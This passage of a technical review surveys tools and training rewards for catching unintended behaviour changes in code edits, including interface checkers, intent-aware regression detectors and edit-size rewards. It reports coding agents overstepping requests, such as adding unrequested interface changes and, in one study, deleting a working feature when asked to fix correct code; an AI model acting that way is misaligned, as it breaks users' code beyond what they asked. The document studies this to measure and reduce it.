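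GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger model, gave many more warnings. It flagged 197 of the 217 edits, including all 64 that the developer had flagged. Many of the other 133 warnings concerned code outside the diff, such as a subclass that might override a newly extracted method, even though the prompt limited the model to the diff. Such an override is possible, and the maintainer of a public library might want to know about it. But a check that flags 91% of refactorings doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to inspect.

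Poon and Miceli Barone tried to train a model to judge whether two programs are equivalent. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote Haskell functions, either preserving their behavior and supplying a proof, or changing it and supplying an input that showed the difference. Liquid Haskell, a verification tool, checked the proofs, and running the code checked the inputs. A second copy then judged whether each pair was equivalent without being given the proof or input. They fine-tuned this second copy on its correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

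Its accuracy on unseen pairs from the same source barely changed, rising from 88.2% to 88.8%. On EquiBench, a separate benchmark, it improved by up to 13.3 percentage points. It reached 69.8% on Python programs with renamed variables and 57.4% on programs with different algorithms. On three sets of lower-level code, it scored between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

Proofs were also much harder to obtain than counterexamples. Only 34 of 1,750 attempts to write an equivalent program with a valid proof succeeded, compared with 903 of 1,750 attempts to write a different program and show the difference. A proof of equivalence has to cover every input, while one input is enough to prove a difference. With Trivet, a loop-free refutation cost about 8 cents and a proof cost $1.47.

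Poon and Miceli Barone argue that the few equivalence proofs were especially valuable. Training on both proofs and counterexamples gave 69.8% on renamed variables, while training only on counterexamples gave 61.4% despite using almost twice as many examples. But with similar numbers of examples, the judge trained with proofs did worse on renamed variables (63.2% against 65.8%) and only slightly better on different algorithms (55.5% against 53.3%). This is weak evidence that the model learned something from the proofs that it could not have learned from counterexamples.

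## Comparing public interfaces before and after an edit

Tests and proofs can both miss Patch D, which renames a parameter. The callers it breaks may be in other companies' code, which the shop's developers can't run. But all these callers depend on the same few facts about `order_total`, such as its name, its parameters and their defaults. A tool can extract these facts from both versions and compare them in seconds, without tests, generated inputs or access to the callers.

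Some outside callers are public, so a library's developers could test those directly. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies, including one that ran the test suites of open-source projects that depend on a given JavaScript package. These tests caught 60% of breaking updates, but about 38% of the projects failed to build. This method also can't cover private callers.

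### Extracting, matching and classifying

The first step is to list every public name with its details. Python can produce the entry for one function itself. Here `new` is patch D:

```python
import inspect

inspect.signature(old)  # (items, discount=0)
inspect.signature(new)  # (items, discount_pct=0)
```

The tool then matches the entries by full name. A function that appears only in the old list counts as removed, so a renamed function shows up as one removal and one addition. Finally, the tool applies compatibility rules to each difference. For `order_total`, the rules would look like this:

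| Change | Existing calls affected |
|---|---|
| Remove or rename the function | All of them |
| Add a required parameter | All of them |
| Rename `discount` | Those that pass it by name |
| Add an optional parameter before `discount` | Those that pass the discount by position |
| Change the default discount from 0 to 5 | Those that leave the discount out |
| Add an optional parameter at the end | None |

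A changed default doesn't cause an error, so callers may not notice it. The machine-learning library scikit-learn changed one default in its `SVC` classifier from `"auto"` to `"scale"`, which increased the model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 in an example that Chen and colleagues cite. A change that lowered accuracy would not have caused an error either.

The rules also depend on the language. Latappy, Degueule and colleagues (2025) explain in *Roseau* that when a Java method starts to throw a new checked exception, which callers have to handle or declare, existing callers fail to compile, but copies compiled earlier still run. Python functions don't declare their exceptions, so comparing signatures can't show that patch A removed a `KeyError`.

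Edits to internal code can change the public interface. Suppose a public Java class inherits from an internal one, and a developer adds a method to the internal class that every subclass must implement. Any customer who has extended the public class now has to implement that method. Latappy and colleagues' tool detects this because it works out what each public class inherits before comparing versions.

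### Tools for Python, Java and Rust

AexPy compares two versions of a Python package and grades each difference by severity. It loads the package to determine what each name refers to, and uses a static type checker to fill in missing types. Loading a package runs its top-level code, but AexPy doesn't need to call the functions it compares. According to Chen and colleagues' review, AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes, and 93.5% of its reports were correct.

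Latappy and colleagues compared their Java tool, Roseau, with two established ones on 267 small artificial changes, of which 181 were breaking. They determined which changes were breaking by compiling and linking a small client program against each new version.

| Tool | Share of reports that were correct | Share of breaking changes found |
|---|---|---|
| japicmp | 90% | 82% |
| Revapi | 85% | 97% |
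| Roseau | 98% | 99% |

These scores are probably higher than the tools would get in practice, since each test case changed only one thing. Roseau's developers also revised the benchmark themselves. Roseau compared the source code of each of 60 popular libraries in under two seconds, and Java's four-million-line standard library in 19 seconds. The older tools need compiled code, and packaging a single commit of Google's Guava library took 69 seconds on average. Roseau could update its list of Guava's interface for a new commit in 81 milliseconds, fast enough to run after every edit an agent makes.

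The Rust tool cargo-semver-checks compares data that the language's documentation generator produces for each version. By the Rust Project's count, it now has 245 rules, about twice as many as at the end of 2024. It still misses some obvious breakage, such as a change in a parameter's type from an integer to a string. The Rust Project plans to catch such changes by generating a small program that compiles only if the new type is compatible.

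In *Semver violations are common, better tooling is the answer*, Nowak and Gruevski (2023) checked the tool's reports with similar programs called witnesses, which compile with the old version of a library but not with the new one. For patch D, the Python equivalent would be `order_total([], discount=10)`, which returns 0 under the old code and raises a `TypeError` under the new. A witness proves that the change can break a caller, but not that any real caller uses the function that way.

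Nowak and Gruevski's team scanned more than 14,000 releases of the 1,000 most downloaded Rust packages, choosing releases whose version numbers indicated compatibility. They confirmed 3,062 compatibility violations, in 3.2% of the releases. They discarded about 10,000 other reports as false or inconclusive, so fewer than a quarter of the reports were confirmed. More than 6,000 of the discarded reports concerned items that developers had deliberately hidden from the documentation. The scanning tool has changed a lot since 2023, so these results are weak evidence about its accuracy today.

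### Breaking changes by agents and people

Ferdous, Banik and colleagues applied a similar check to AI agents' work in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*. They started with 7,191 pull requests from agents and 1,402 from people, all in Python projects, and kept those that belonged to five types of task. Their detector looks for 17 patterns of breaking change, taken from the research behind AexPy. A patch here is the change to one file in one commit. The overall shares flagged, which were 3.45% for agents and 7.40% for people, look different when split by task:

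| Task | Agents' patches flagged | Human patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had a lower rate than humans for features and bug fixes but a higher rate for all other tasks. Outside feature work, the human rate was at most 5.32% for any task, so the overall human rate of 7.40% is possible only if at least 86% of the human patches were for features.

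A few large pull requests may also have pushed up the human rate. Among pull requests with at least one flagged patch, those by humans averaged at least nine flagged patches, compared with one or two for those by agents.

The refactoring rates are the most relevant to unintended changes, because a refactoring isn't supposed to change behavior. But a developer may have asked the agent to rename or delete a public function and called that refactoring. Ferdous and colleagues didn't compare the flagged changes with the requests, so their figures don't measure how many were unintended.

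AexPy needs two complete versions of a package, so the team wrote a tool that reconstructs code from the fragments in a diff. A fragment may not show that a function is nested inside another one, where outside code can't call it, and the team warns that this may inflate the counts. The detector would also flag a function that a pull request adds in one commit and renames in the next, even though no outside caller could have used it.

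Two of the researchers each reviewed 94 flagged patches. One agreed with the detector on 90 of them and the other on 88, so the structural changes it reports are mostly real. The sample contained no unflagged patches, so the review doesn't measure how many breaking changes the detector missed.

### Interface changes beyond the request

An agent can change an interface because it is trying to be thorough. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a coding agent worked with two others, one that reviewed its plans and code and one that criticized the reviews. In the SWE-bench Verified task astropy-14182, the agent had to add a `header_rows` argument to the part of an astronomy library that writes tables as formatted text. Working alone, it wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests.

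With the reviewers, the agent added the argument but also removed the class variable `start_line = 3` and added a `read()` method. This 32-line patch failed the tests. Qiu and Gill trace the extra changes to the planning stage, when the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request.

An interface comparison would probably flag the removed variable and treat the new argument and method as compatible. The flag would be a good reason for a reviewer to look closer, but it wouldn't prove that the removal was a mistake. The fix that astropy's developers released also removes `start_line = 3` and adds a `read()` method, so the agent's patch probably failed because of how it made these changes, not because they were outside the request. Overall, the reviewing agents raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved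 from 71.6% to 75.2%.

Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, looked for warning signs in 1,350 model-written refactorings. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 each refactored the same 450 Java files. Each model received one file at a time, with no information about which public methods the rest of the project used. Overall, 8.7% of the refactorings failed to preserve the file's public method signatures (13.8% for Gemini, 6.7% for GPT-5.5 and 5.8% for Claude).

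Some of the checks also cover the code inside methods. One covers calls to `assert` or `fail`, which stop a program when something is wrong, and 42.9% of the refactorings failed it. This is the most alarming result, but it may mostly reflect the files or the check itself, because exactly 193 refactorings failed for each of the three models. Identical counts would be unlikely if the models' edits had caused the failures.

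Waseem and colleagues also compared their workflow with a single prompt on 150 of the files. The prompt asked the same models to preserve public interfaces, while the workflow gave them explicit constraints on the public interface and specific instructions for each design problem. The workflow preserved public signatures in 92.0% of cases, compared with 75.1% for the single prompt. Its edits were also much smaller, with a median of 14 changed lines compared with 65, which may explain part of the difference. Waseem and colleagues caution that passing their checks doesn't prove that behavior stayed the same. Structural checks also have little to find in many edits. Only 13 of 154 pull requests had one of the structural risk patterns that ORION, a tool for checking pull requests, looks for.

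### Flagged changes that break nobody

Removing a public function is harmless if nobody calls it, but a compatibility rule will flag it anyway. Chen and colleagues report that japicmp lists far more breaking changes than actually stop client projects from compiling. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) cites research on Java packages in which 11.58% of dependency updates contained a breaking change that affected the client.

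These low numbers don't necessarily mean that the flagged changes are safe, because many projects avoid breakage by not upgrading. Some tools reduce false alarms by checking whether a client's code can reach the changed function, but this works only for clients whose code is available. For a function used only within one repository, a search for its callers may be enough. Maintainers of a public library usually have to treat a removal as breaking without knowing whether it will affect anyone.

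### Behavior changes behind the same interface

Patches A, B and C keep the old function's signature, so an interface comparison catches patch D but not patch C. If the shop added type annotations declaring that `order_total` takes whole numbers and returns a whole number, a type checker would reject patch C because `/` produces a floating-point number. The interface comparison would still miss patch C, since the declared types are the same in both versions.

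Comparing signatures can miss even a changed default. Python functions often declare a default of `None` and set the real value in the body. If `order_total` did this, a patch could change the default discount from 0% to 5% without changing the signature.

Published libraries also change behavior without changing their interfaces. Chen and colleagues describe a change to jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, that altered how one method escapes special characters in its output. The method's signature stayed the same, but client tests that expected particular HTML failed. In a collection of 1,519 breaking changes to JavaScript packages, 68.1% changed behavior but not the interface, so an interface checker could have caught at most the remaining 31.9%.

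In the Java research, by contrast, 2.30% of updates changed behavior in a way that client tests detected. Client tests exercise only part of a library, so this figure doesn't show that such changes are rare in Java. It also isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure, because it is a share of all updates rather than of breaking changes.

Matching signatures before and after an edit are good evidence that existing calls will still fit the function, but weak evidence that it will do what its callers expect. A signature records only what the developers chose to declare, and under Hyrum's Law some callers will also depend on undeclared behavior, such as the exact wording of an error message. Adding more detail to the signatures won't capture all of these dependencies.

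Convention also partly determines what counts as part of the interface. Rust developers can hide an item from the documentation while leaving it available to other packages, and changing such an item usually doesn't count as a breaking change. Hyrum's Law predicts that some people will use it anyway. Conventions also change over time. Nowak and Gruevski explain that in 2018 a comment was enough to warn users that a Rust type might gain new variants. By 2023, adding a variant counted as a breaking change unless the type carried a formal marker, even if the old comment was still there.

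## Telling intended differences from unintended ones

Most useful edits change behavior on purpose, so a behavioral difference between two versions isn't necessarily a fault. Pradel labeled 164 differences that the tool Testora had found in real pull requests and judged 139 of them intended. Reporting every difference as a fault would therefore have been wrong 85% of the time. Before choosing a test or a proof, a developer needs a way to decide which differences the request allows.

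Patch C shows the problem on a small scale. It gives a total for orders without a quantity, as the developer asked, but it also stops rounding discounted totals, which nobody asked for. Comparing the two versions reveals both differences but not which one is a fault. There are five main candidates for the oracle:

| Oracle | What it offers in the shop example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The request text | A reason to expect a total for orders without a quantity | It doesn't mention discounts, so the judge has to infer that they should stay the same |
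| The old tests | Exact results for the cases they cover | A test that expects the `KeyError` would fail on a correct patch |
| A reference patch | A correct total for every order | Nobody has one before the work is done, and it may be one of several good solutions |
| A written list of preserved and changed behaviors | A rule for each kind of order | Somebody has to write the list, and it may be wrong or incomplete |
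| A human | A decision on any difference | People have time to look at only a few |

### Judging a difference from the pull request's text

Testora relies on the request text. It has a language model write up to 40 tests for the changed code and runs each test on both versions. It drops any test that raises an exception on both, reruns the others to remove unstable results, and shortens each remaining test. The model then receives the test, both outputs, the code change and everything the developers wrote about it. It answers five questions:

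1. Is the difference noteworthy, or only a detail such as the wording of a warning?
2. Is it probably due to randomness?
3. Does the test use only the project's public functions?
4. Are the inputs legal according to the documentation?
5. Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if it is noteworthy and not random, the test calls public functions with legal inputs, and the new output doesn't match the developer's intent. Only the last condition is about intent, but the other four remove many false alarms. When Pradel asked GPT-4o mini only about intent, it caught 91% of the unintended differences, but just 24% of its warnings were correct. When asked about all five conditions, it caught 60%, and 58% of its warnings were correct.

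The same difference can be acceptable in one pull request and suspicious in another. One SciPy pull request aimed to make the `logsumexp` function more precise, and it changed a result after the fourteenth decimal place. Testora classified this difference as intended because of the stated aim. In a pull request that only renamed variables, the same difference would deserve a closer look.

Pradel ran Testora on hundreds of pull requests from four Python projects, and it found unintended changes in 30. In 19 of these, the developers had unknowingly accepted a new bug. Pradel reported the 13 bugs still present, and the developers confirmed ten and fixed eight. A check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model use.

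The other 11 pull requests had accidentally fixed a bug. For example, one was meant to speed up grouping in pandas but also stopped an exception that occurred when the grouping column contained `None`. This was an unintended behavior change but not a regression. Maintainers may still want to know about it, for instance to list the fix in the release notes.

### Weak and strong catches at Meta

Becker and colleagues call a test a weak catch if it detects a difference, passing on the old code and failing on the new code. It is also a strong catch if the failure reveals a real bug.

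Meta's intent-aware method writes tests for ways the requested change could go wrong. Meta also tried a simpler method that ignores the change's purpose and treats the change itself as a bug to expose. The simpler method produced a weak catch for 4.0% of high-risk changes, about half the rate of the intent-aware one. Knowing the intent therefore helps a tool find differences, though this comparison doesn't show that more of them were bugs.

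Automatic assessors then estimate whether each weak catch is a strong one. Some are fixed rules. If a test failed because its mock of another service was faulty, the failure probably has nothing to do with the change. If a value flipped from true to false and nobody edited the expression that computes it, the failure is more suspicious. Any difference in behavior is suspicious when the change was meant to refactor or remove unused code. The other assessors are language models that read the change, its inferred purpose and the test failure.

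Becker and colleagues studied 600 weak catches by hand and concluded that they could discard those with the lowest scores, which cut human review by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded catches were false alarms, but they point out that this figure isn't impressive in itself, because almost all weak catches are false alarms. They believe they lost no real bugs, based on experience rather than measurement.

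The three assessors also disagreed a lot, with agreement among their scores close to chance. Becker and colleagues think the assessors may pick up different kinds of evidence, and there is some support for this. With the simpler method, all three rated failures as real more often when developers had rejected or abandoned the change. With the intent-aware method, that difference was not statistically significant for any of them.

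At Meta, the final oracle is the engineer who wrote the change. The team describes the difference to the engineer and asks whether it is expected, instead of sending a failing test. If an expression that used to be true is now false, the engineer can dismiss the report quickly, but a question about the order of elements in a large data structure takes much longer. Becker and colleagues argue that more false alarms are acceptable when each one is easy to dismiss.

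### Writing down what should stay the same

Testora judges intent only after a difference appears. Another approach is to write down the expected behavior first. A list for the shop might have two entries:

- **Preserved:** if every item has a quantity, the total is the same as before.
- **Changed:** an item without a quantity counts as one unit.

*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a pull request and its linked issues into assertions of this kind, then checks them with a small program containing both versions of the changed function. This can also expose a requested change that is missing. In one case, the developers of the Python library marshmallow wanted its URL validator to accept file addresses without a host name. The new version accepted addresses starting with `file://` but still rejected `FILE://`. Both versions rejected the uppercase form,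 so comparing their outputs would show no difference, but PatchGuru's assertion failed.

On 400 pull requests that each changed one function, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct, and Testora gave 22, of which seven were correct. The comparison somewhat favors PatchGuru, because its total includes incomplete fixes like the marshmallow one, which Testora isn't designed to find. In seven of PatchGuru's 24 cases, the new behavior was fine and the description was inaccurate. Each check cost about $0.07 and took nine minutes.

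Few of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from misreading the developer's intent. Eight came from unrealistic inputs and three from wrong assertions about what the developer wanted. In two of those three cases, the model had inferred the intent correctly but wrote assertions that contradicted it.

### How ORION works

ORION, the tool by Fu and colleagues, also starts from a written list but can handle pull requests that change several functions. It works in four stages:

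1. A language model summarizes the purpose of the pull request, including any declared breaking changes. A code analysis finds the changed functions and flags risky edits, such as a removed parameter or a new default.
2. For each important function, the model writes a `preserved_behavior` list and a `changed_behavior` list. It also notes what a test needs to set up and which new paths through the code to try.
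3. The model writes up to 24 tests, each linked to an entry on a list. ORION then looks for entries without a test and adds up to 40 more. It repairs syntax and import errors but doesn't alter what a test checks.
4. ORION runs every test on both versions and decides whether any difference is a regression.

Fixed rules settle the simplest cases in the last stage. Identical results are clean, and ORION ignores failures caused by a broken test environment. For the rest, a language model answers five yes/no questions:

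1. Is there an observable difference between the two versions?
2. Does a test now fail in a way that `changed_behavior` doesn't cover?
3. Does a different exception violate `preserved_behavior`?
4. Does a different return value or printed output violate `preserved_behavior`, rather than reflect an intended change?
5. Is the new version at least twice as slow, without an intended trade-off?

A test counts as evidence of a regression if the answers to question 1 and at least one other question are yes. One such test is enough to flag the whole pull request.

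In the yt-dlp example, the `preserved_behavior` list led ORION to write a test that builds a post with a working Vimeo embed. The test passed on the old version and crashed on the new one. According to Fu and colleagues, Testora missed this regression because it followed the description and tested only invalid embeds.

### Results on RegBench-Py

To test ORION, Fu and colleagues built RegBench-Py, a benchmark of 154 pull requests from 65 Python projects. They looked for regression reports in which developers had named the pull request responsible, then removed uncertain cases and versions they couldn't build. This left 77 pull requests that caused regressions. They added 77 clean ones, chosen because no identified bug fix had touched their changed lines for a year.

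In the table, precision is the share of flagged pull requests that caused a regression, and recall is the share of regressions that the tool caught. The counts follow from these two figures.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Regressions caught (of 77) | Clean pull requests flagged (of 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.590 | 0.636 | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Code, with Sonnet 5 | 0.711 | 0.416 | 32 | 13 |
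| Testora, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.529 | 0.234 | 18 | 16 |
| Codex | 0.583 | 0.182 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | 0.737 | 0.182 | 14 | 5 |

ORION caught the most regressions, but it also flagged 44% of the clean pull requests. Fu and colleagues rank the tools by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and ORION scores highest at 0.61. On a benchmark where half the cases are regressions, though, a tool that flagged everything would score 0.67. Claude Code classified slightly more pull requests correctly than ORION did (62% against 60%).

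In most projects, far fewer than half of pull requests cause regressions. If 5% did, then among 1,000 pull requests, a tool with ORION's error rates would catch about 32 of the 50 regressions and raise about 420 false alarms. These error rates would also make the tool's verdicts a noisy training reward.

The labels have weaknesses too. Developers had noticed all 77 regressions, so these may be easier to detect than typical ones. Some of the 34 false alarms may be correct, because "clean" pull requests can contain bugs nobody has found. On the other hand, only 38 of ORION's 49 correct verdicts were based on evidence related to the regression developers had reported.

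Fu and colleagues removed parts of ORION to see which ones helped. When the model wrote tests directly from the code change, without the lists or the analysis behind them, recall fell from 0.636 to 0.260. When they kept the lists for writing tests but withheld them and the stated purpose from the final judgment, recall fell only to 0.610, a drop smaller than the usual variation between runs, and precision hardly changed. The lists seem to help mainly by focusing the tests on the right behavior, and there is little evidence that they help the model decide whether a difference is intended.

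Another result supports this. About 61 of ORION's 83 warnings involved an entry on a `preserved_behavior` list, and about half of those were correct, which is no better than picking pull requests at random from this benchmark.

A direct comparison of ORION and PatchGuru had no clear winner. PatchGuru could finish only 33 of the 154 pull requests, 12 of which had caused regressions. With DeepSeek, each tool caught two of the 12, while PatchGuru flagged five clean pull requests and ORION six. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PatchGuru caught one regression and flagged three clean pull requests, while ORION caught two and flagged seven. Both tools caught too few regressions to be much use on these cases.

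ORION also found bugs that developers didn't know about. Fu and colleagues ran it on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from NetworkX, SymPy, FastAPI and Keras, and it gave 28 warnings. Later changes had already removed the behavior behind nine of them. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight. In one, a NetworkX function that matches the nodes of two graphs returned the mapping in reverse.

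ORION flagged under 2% of pull requests in the field run, compared with 44% of the clean ones in the benchmark. Fu and colleagues don't explain this gap, so new users would find it hard to predict how many false alarms they would see. The field run also can't show how many regressions ORION missed.

### When the request is vague

Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because no judge can tell from a vague request exactly which differences are intended. Suppose an order in the shop contains `"qty": None`. The old code and patch A both raise a `TypeError`, but the patch with `i.get("qty") or 1` charges for one unit. The request doesn't literally cover this order, because the `"qty"` entry exists. But a developer who asked for missing quantities to count as one might well have meant `None` too.

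Real requests have gaps like this, which is the main reason Wang and colleagues couldn't judge most of the differences they inspected between agents' patches and reference patches. The share they couldn't judge is probably higher than it would be for ordinary edits, because both patches had already passed the project's tests, which removed many of the clear failures. Wu and colleagues recommend treating "behaves differently" and "is wrong" as separate findings. They consider a difference strong evidence of a fault only when the input is legal and the expected result follows from the requirement.

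Vagueness is a good reason to let a judge answer "unclear" and ask the developer, as Meta does, but a weaker reason to give up on automatic judgment. Some requests only look vague because part of the context is missing. For example, the description of the marshmallow pull request didn't mention that file addresses may lack a host name, but PatchGuru found this in the linked issue. Many unintended changes are also clearly outside the request, even when it is vague. For example, a request about missing quantities gives no reason to stop rounding discounts, however loosely someone reads it.

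### Tasks where the intended change is known

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which D, the intended-change region, is empty or known. Refactorings are one option. Another is to have a model repair a deliberately damaged function, because the original function gives the right result for every input.

Outside such experiments, D is hard to define. For security patches, Sarker and Lahiri used the natural rule that D contains the inputs that crash the old program, but it doesn't always hold. In one example from OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, the program crashed when a status code was 0. The developer's fix also made the function return an error for negative codes, where the old version had continued without crashing. Under the rule, this second change is a fault, although the developer intended it.

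Sarker and Lahiri reduced the false alarms from 18% to 13% by requiring a model to describe an externally visible effect of the difference. The share of faulty patches they caught fell by only two percentage points.

The label "refactoring" isn't fully reliable either. One of Testora's accidental bug fixes came from a marshmallow pull request that its developer had called a minor refactor. Controlled tasks therefore work well for measuring how often a model changes behavior, but a judge is still needed when the request is a bug fix or a new feature.

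The wording of a request can also affect the result. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were asked to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and removed the new feature in the other five. The request to fix the code probably led the agents to assume it was wrong. When they also had a rule checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Many of the unnecessary edits may have been harmless, but removing a feature changes behavior.

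### Pull requests written by agents

The evaluations of Testora, PatchGuru and ORION used pull requests from established open-source projects, and none reports separate results for agents' work. Wang and colleagues studied agents' patches but used a reference patch as the oracle. Sarker and Lahiri designed their method for AI-generated patches but tested it on developers' patches and altered copies of them.

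If an agent makes an unrequested change and then describes it accurately, a tool that relies on the description may class the change as intended. In the astropy task studied by Qiu and Gill, for example, a description that listed the extra `read()` method would make the method look like part of the request.

Agents' descriptions seem to match their code about as well as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge measured an average similarity between descriptions and code changes of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared pull requests' descriptions with their commit messages, and agents scored 0.86 against 0.88 for people. Accurate descriptions help a human reviewer notice extra changes, but an automatic judge should compare the code with the user's original request, because even a perfect description of the code can't show what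 the user wanted.

Results from human pull requests may also carry over poorly to agents if agents make different kinds of mistakes. The overall number of mistakes may be similar. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no sign that merged pull requests from agents led to more later bugs than those from people, although this comparison excludes pull requests that reviewers rejected.

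There is some evidence that certain kinds of difference predict later failures better than others. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of existing functions, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then worked on follow-up tasks, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. They usually solved fewer tasks when they started from the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Small differences in input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors of these extra failures.

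Current tools have trouble with changes in exceptions. Testora drops every test that raises an exception on both versions, so it would miss a patch that replaces one exception with another. ORION compares exceptions, but Fu and colleagues list oversensitivity to changed exceptions and messages as a likely source of false alarms.

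## Training models on preservation checks

Any check that scores a patch can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues rewarded small diffs and got smaller edits. The second question dividing these approaches is whether rewarding preserved behavior teaches a model anything that rewarding small diffs doesn't.

The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with each reward, and count the unintended behavior changes. Nobody seems to have published this. The available evidence comes from training runs that mix the two rewards or compare ways of turning tests and proofs into a score.

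### Four forms of reward

Suppose the shop's project has 200 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, `test_missing_qty`. Patch C meets the request but breaks one of the 200, `test_odd_cents`. The table shows what four kinds of reward would give patch C, the correct patch A, and a model that returns the old code unchanged:

| Reward | Patch A | Patch C | Old code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
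| Gate: 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate: share of all tests that pass | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Penalty: 1 for meeting the request, minus 0.1 per broken test | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Share of outputs outside D that match the old version's | 1 | about 0.05 | 1 |

A gate never rewards a patch that fails a test, but it gives a patch that fails only one test the same score as one that doesn't load. If every rollout in a group fails, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. Gates are nevertheless common. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes the usual version, which follows SWE-bench and requires all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to pass. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) builds a separate gate for each faulty program. A repair scores 1 only if it passes a given test that the program failed and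 every test that the program already passed.

The pass rate gives partial credit, but here it can't distinguish a patch that damages discounts from one that does nothing. Scoring the damage separately, as a penalty, makes the difference visible. *WEAVE* (2026) uses such a reward, summing several measures of progress on the request and subtracting a term for regressions on previously passing tests. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and at 0.1 per test, patch C still scores nearly as high as patch A.

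Of the three rewards that give partial credit, the share of matching outputs penalizes patch C the most, because the patch changes the total on about 95% of random orders. Patch C breaks only one of 200 tests, which doesn't show how often the totals change. But the matching-output reward also gives full marks for returning the old code, so it has to be combined with a check that the patch meets the request.

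### Rewards for matching a reference text

An older alternative avoids running the code. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on issues from open-source projects. The reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format. Because this method needs no working build, it can use far more of the history of public projects than test-based training can. The trained model clearly outperformed the original Llama.

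Textual similarity discourages unrequested edits only indirectly, because the reference patch usually doesn't contain them. It also shares a weakness with diff size. If patch A is the reference, patch C differs from it by one character and scores almost perfectly, while the harmless patch B scores much lower. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends execution as the main reward for resolving issues whenever a project has usable tests, with similarity only as an auxiliary signal.

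Matching text makes more sense when only one result is right. *AiXapply* (2026) trains small models to merge an already written edit into a complete file. One of its rewards penalizes errors outside the target region more heavily than imperfect edits inside it. This text-based preservation reward suits the task because every other line should stay exactly as it was.

### CROCODIL

*CROCODIL* comes closest to testing both signals, because its reward multiplies one by the other. It grew out of an experiment in which five models edited functions that they or the other models had written. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the four open-weight models made smaller changes to their own code than to other models' code, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The training was meant to stop a model from rewriting unfamiliar code in its own style.

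The reward for a rollout is

R = R_sim × R_exec.

The first factor depends on the size of the edit:

R_sim = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D_m / D_h),

where D = (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). D_m is this quantity for the model's edit and D_h is the same quantity for the developer's edit in the original pull request. A model that changes as much as the developer did gets about 0.75. The second factor depends on what happens when the code runs:

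R_exec = 0.2 · build + 0.4 · pre-edit pass rate + 0.4 · post-edit pass rate.

Build is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The pre-edit tests are those the function passed before the edit, so they check whether the edit broke existing behavior. The post-edit tests are those it failed before the edit, so they check whether the edit made the requested change.

Multiplying the factors means that a tiny edit earns nothing if it fails every test. *BoostAPR* (2026) instead adds a capped penalty for edit size to a score based on the test pass rate. A given amount of extra code then lowers the reward equally whether or not the patch works, whereas under multiplication it lowers the reward more when the patch works, because there is more reward to lose.

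*CROCODIL* trained Olmo3 7B, which had made the largest edits of the five models. The training used 355 Rust tasks, all of which involved editing code written by Qwen3.5 35B. On new projects, the model's edits were roughly half as large as before training. For code written by the four open-weight models, the average edit fell from between 291 and 414 changed characters to between 166 and 233. Giving the untrained model detailed instructions to make only the necessary changes didn't reliably shrink its edits.

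Success rates also rose, except on code that Olmo3 7B had written itself:

| Original code by | Tasks | Built, before training | Built, after | Passed all tests, before | Passed all tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 603 | 32.7% | 41.5% | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 456 | 28.5% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | 79 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 225 | 31.1% | 37.8% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
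| Haiku 4.5 | 518 | 32.6% | 45.8% | 12.4% | 20.8% |

The halving overstates how much smaller the successful edits became. On tasks that the model solved before and after training, the average edit to Qwen's code shrank from 93 characters to 74, and the average edit to GPT-OSS's code shrank from 157 to 106. The average edit to Olmo3.1's code grew slightly, from 94 to 96. Much of the overall reduction therefore came from tasks that the model failed before training, after it, or both.

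In one typical success, the task was to add a single case for a new processor type. The trained model added only the case, while the untrained model also added a new type definition with invalid syntax, which broke the build. The trained model did worse on renames. When a pull request replaced the error type `LexError` with `Reject`, the untrained model replaced it throughout the function, but the trained model kept the old name and broke an unrelated character literal.

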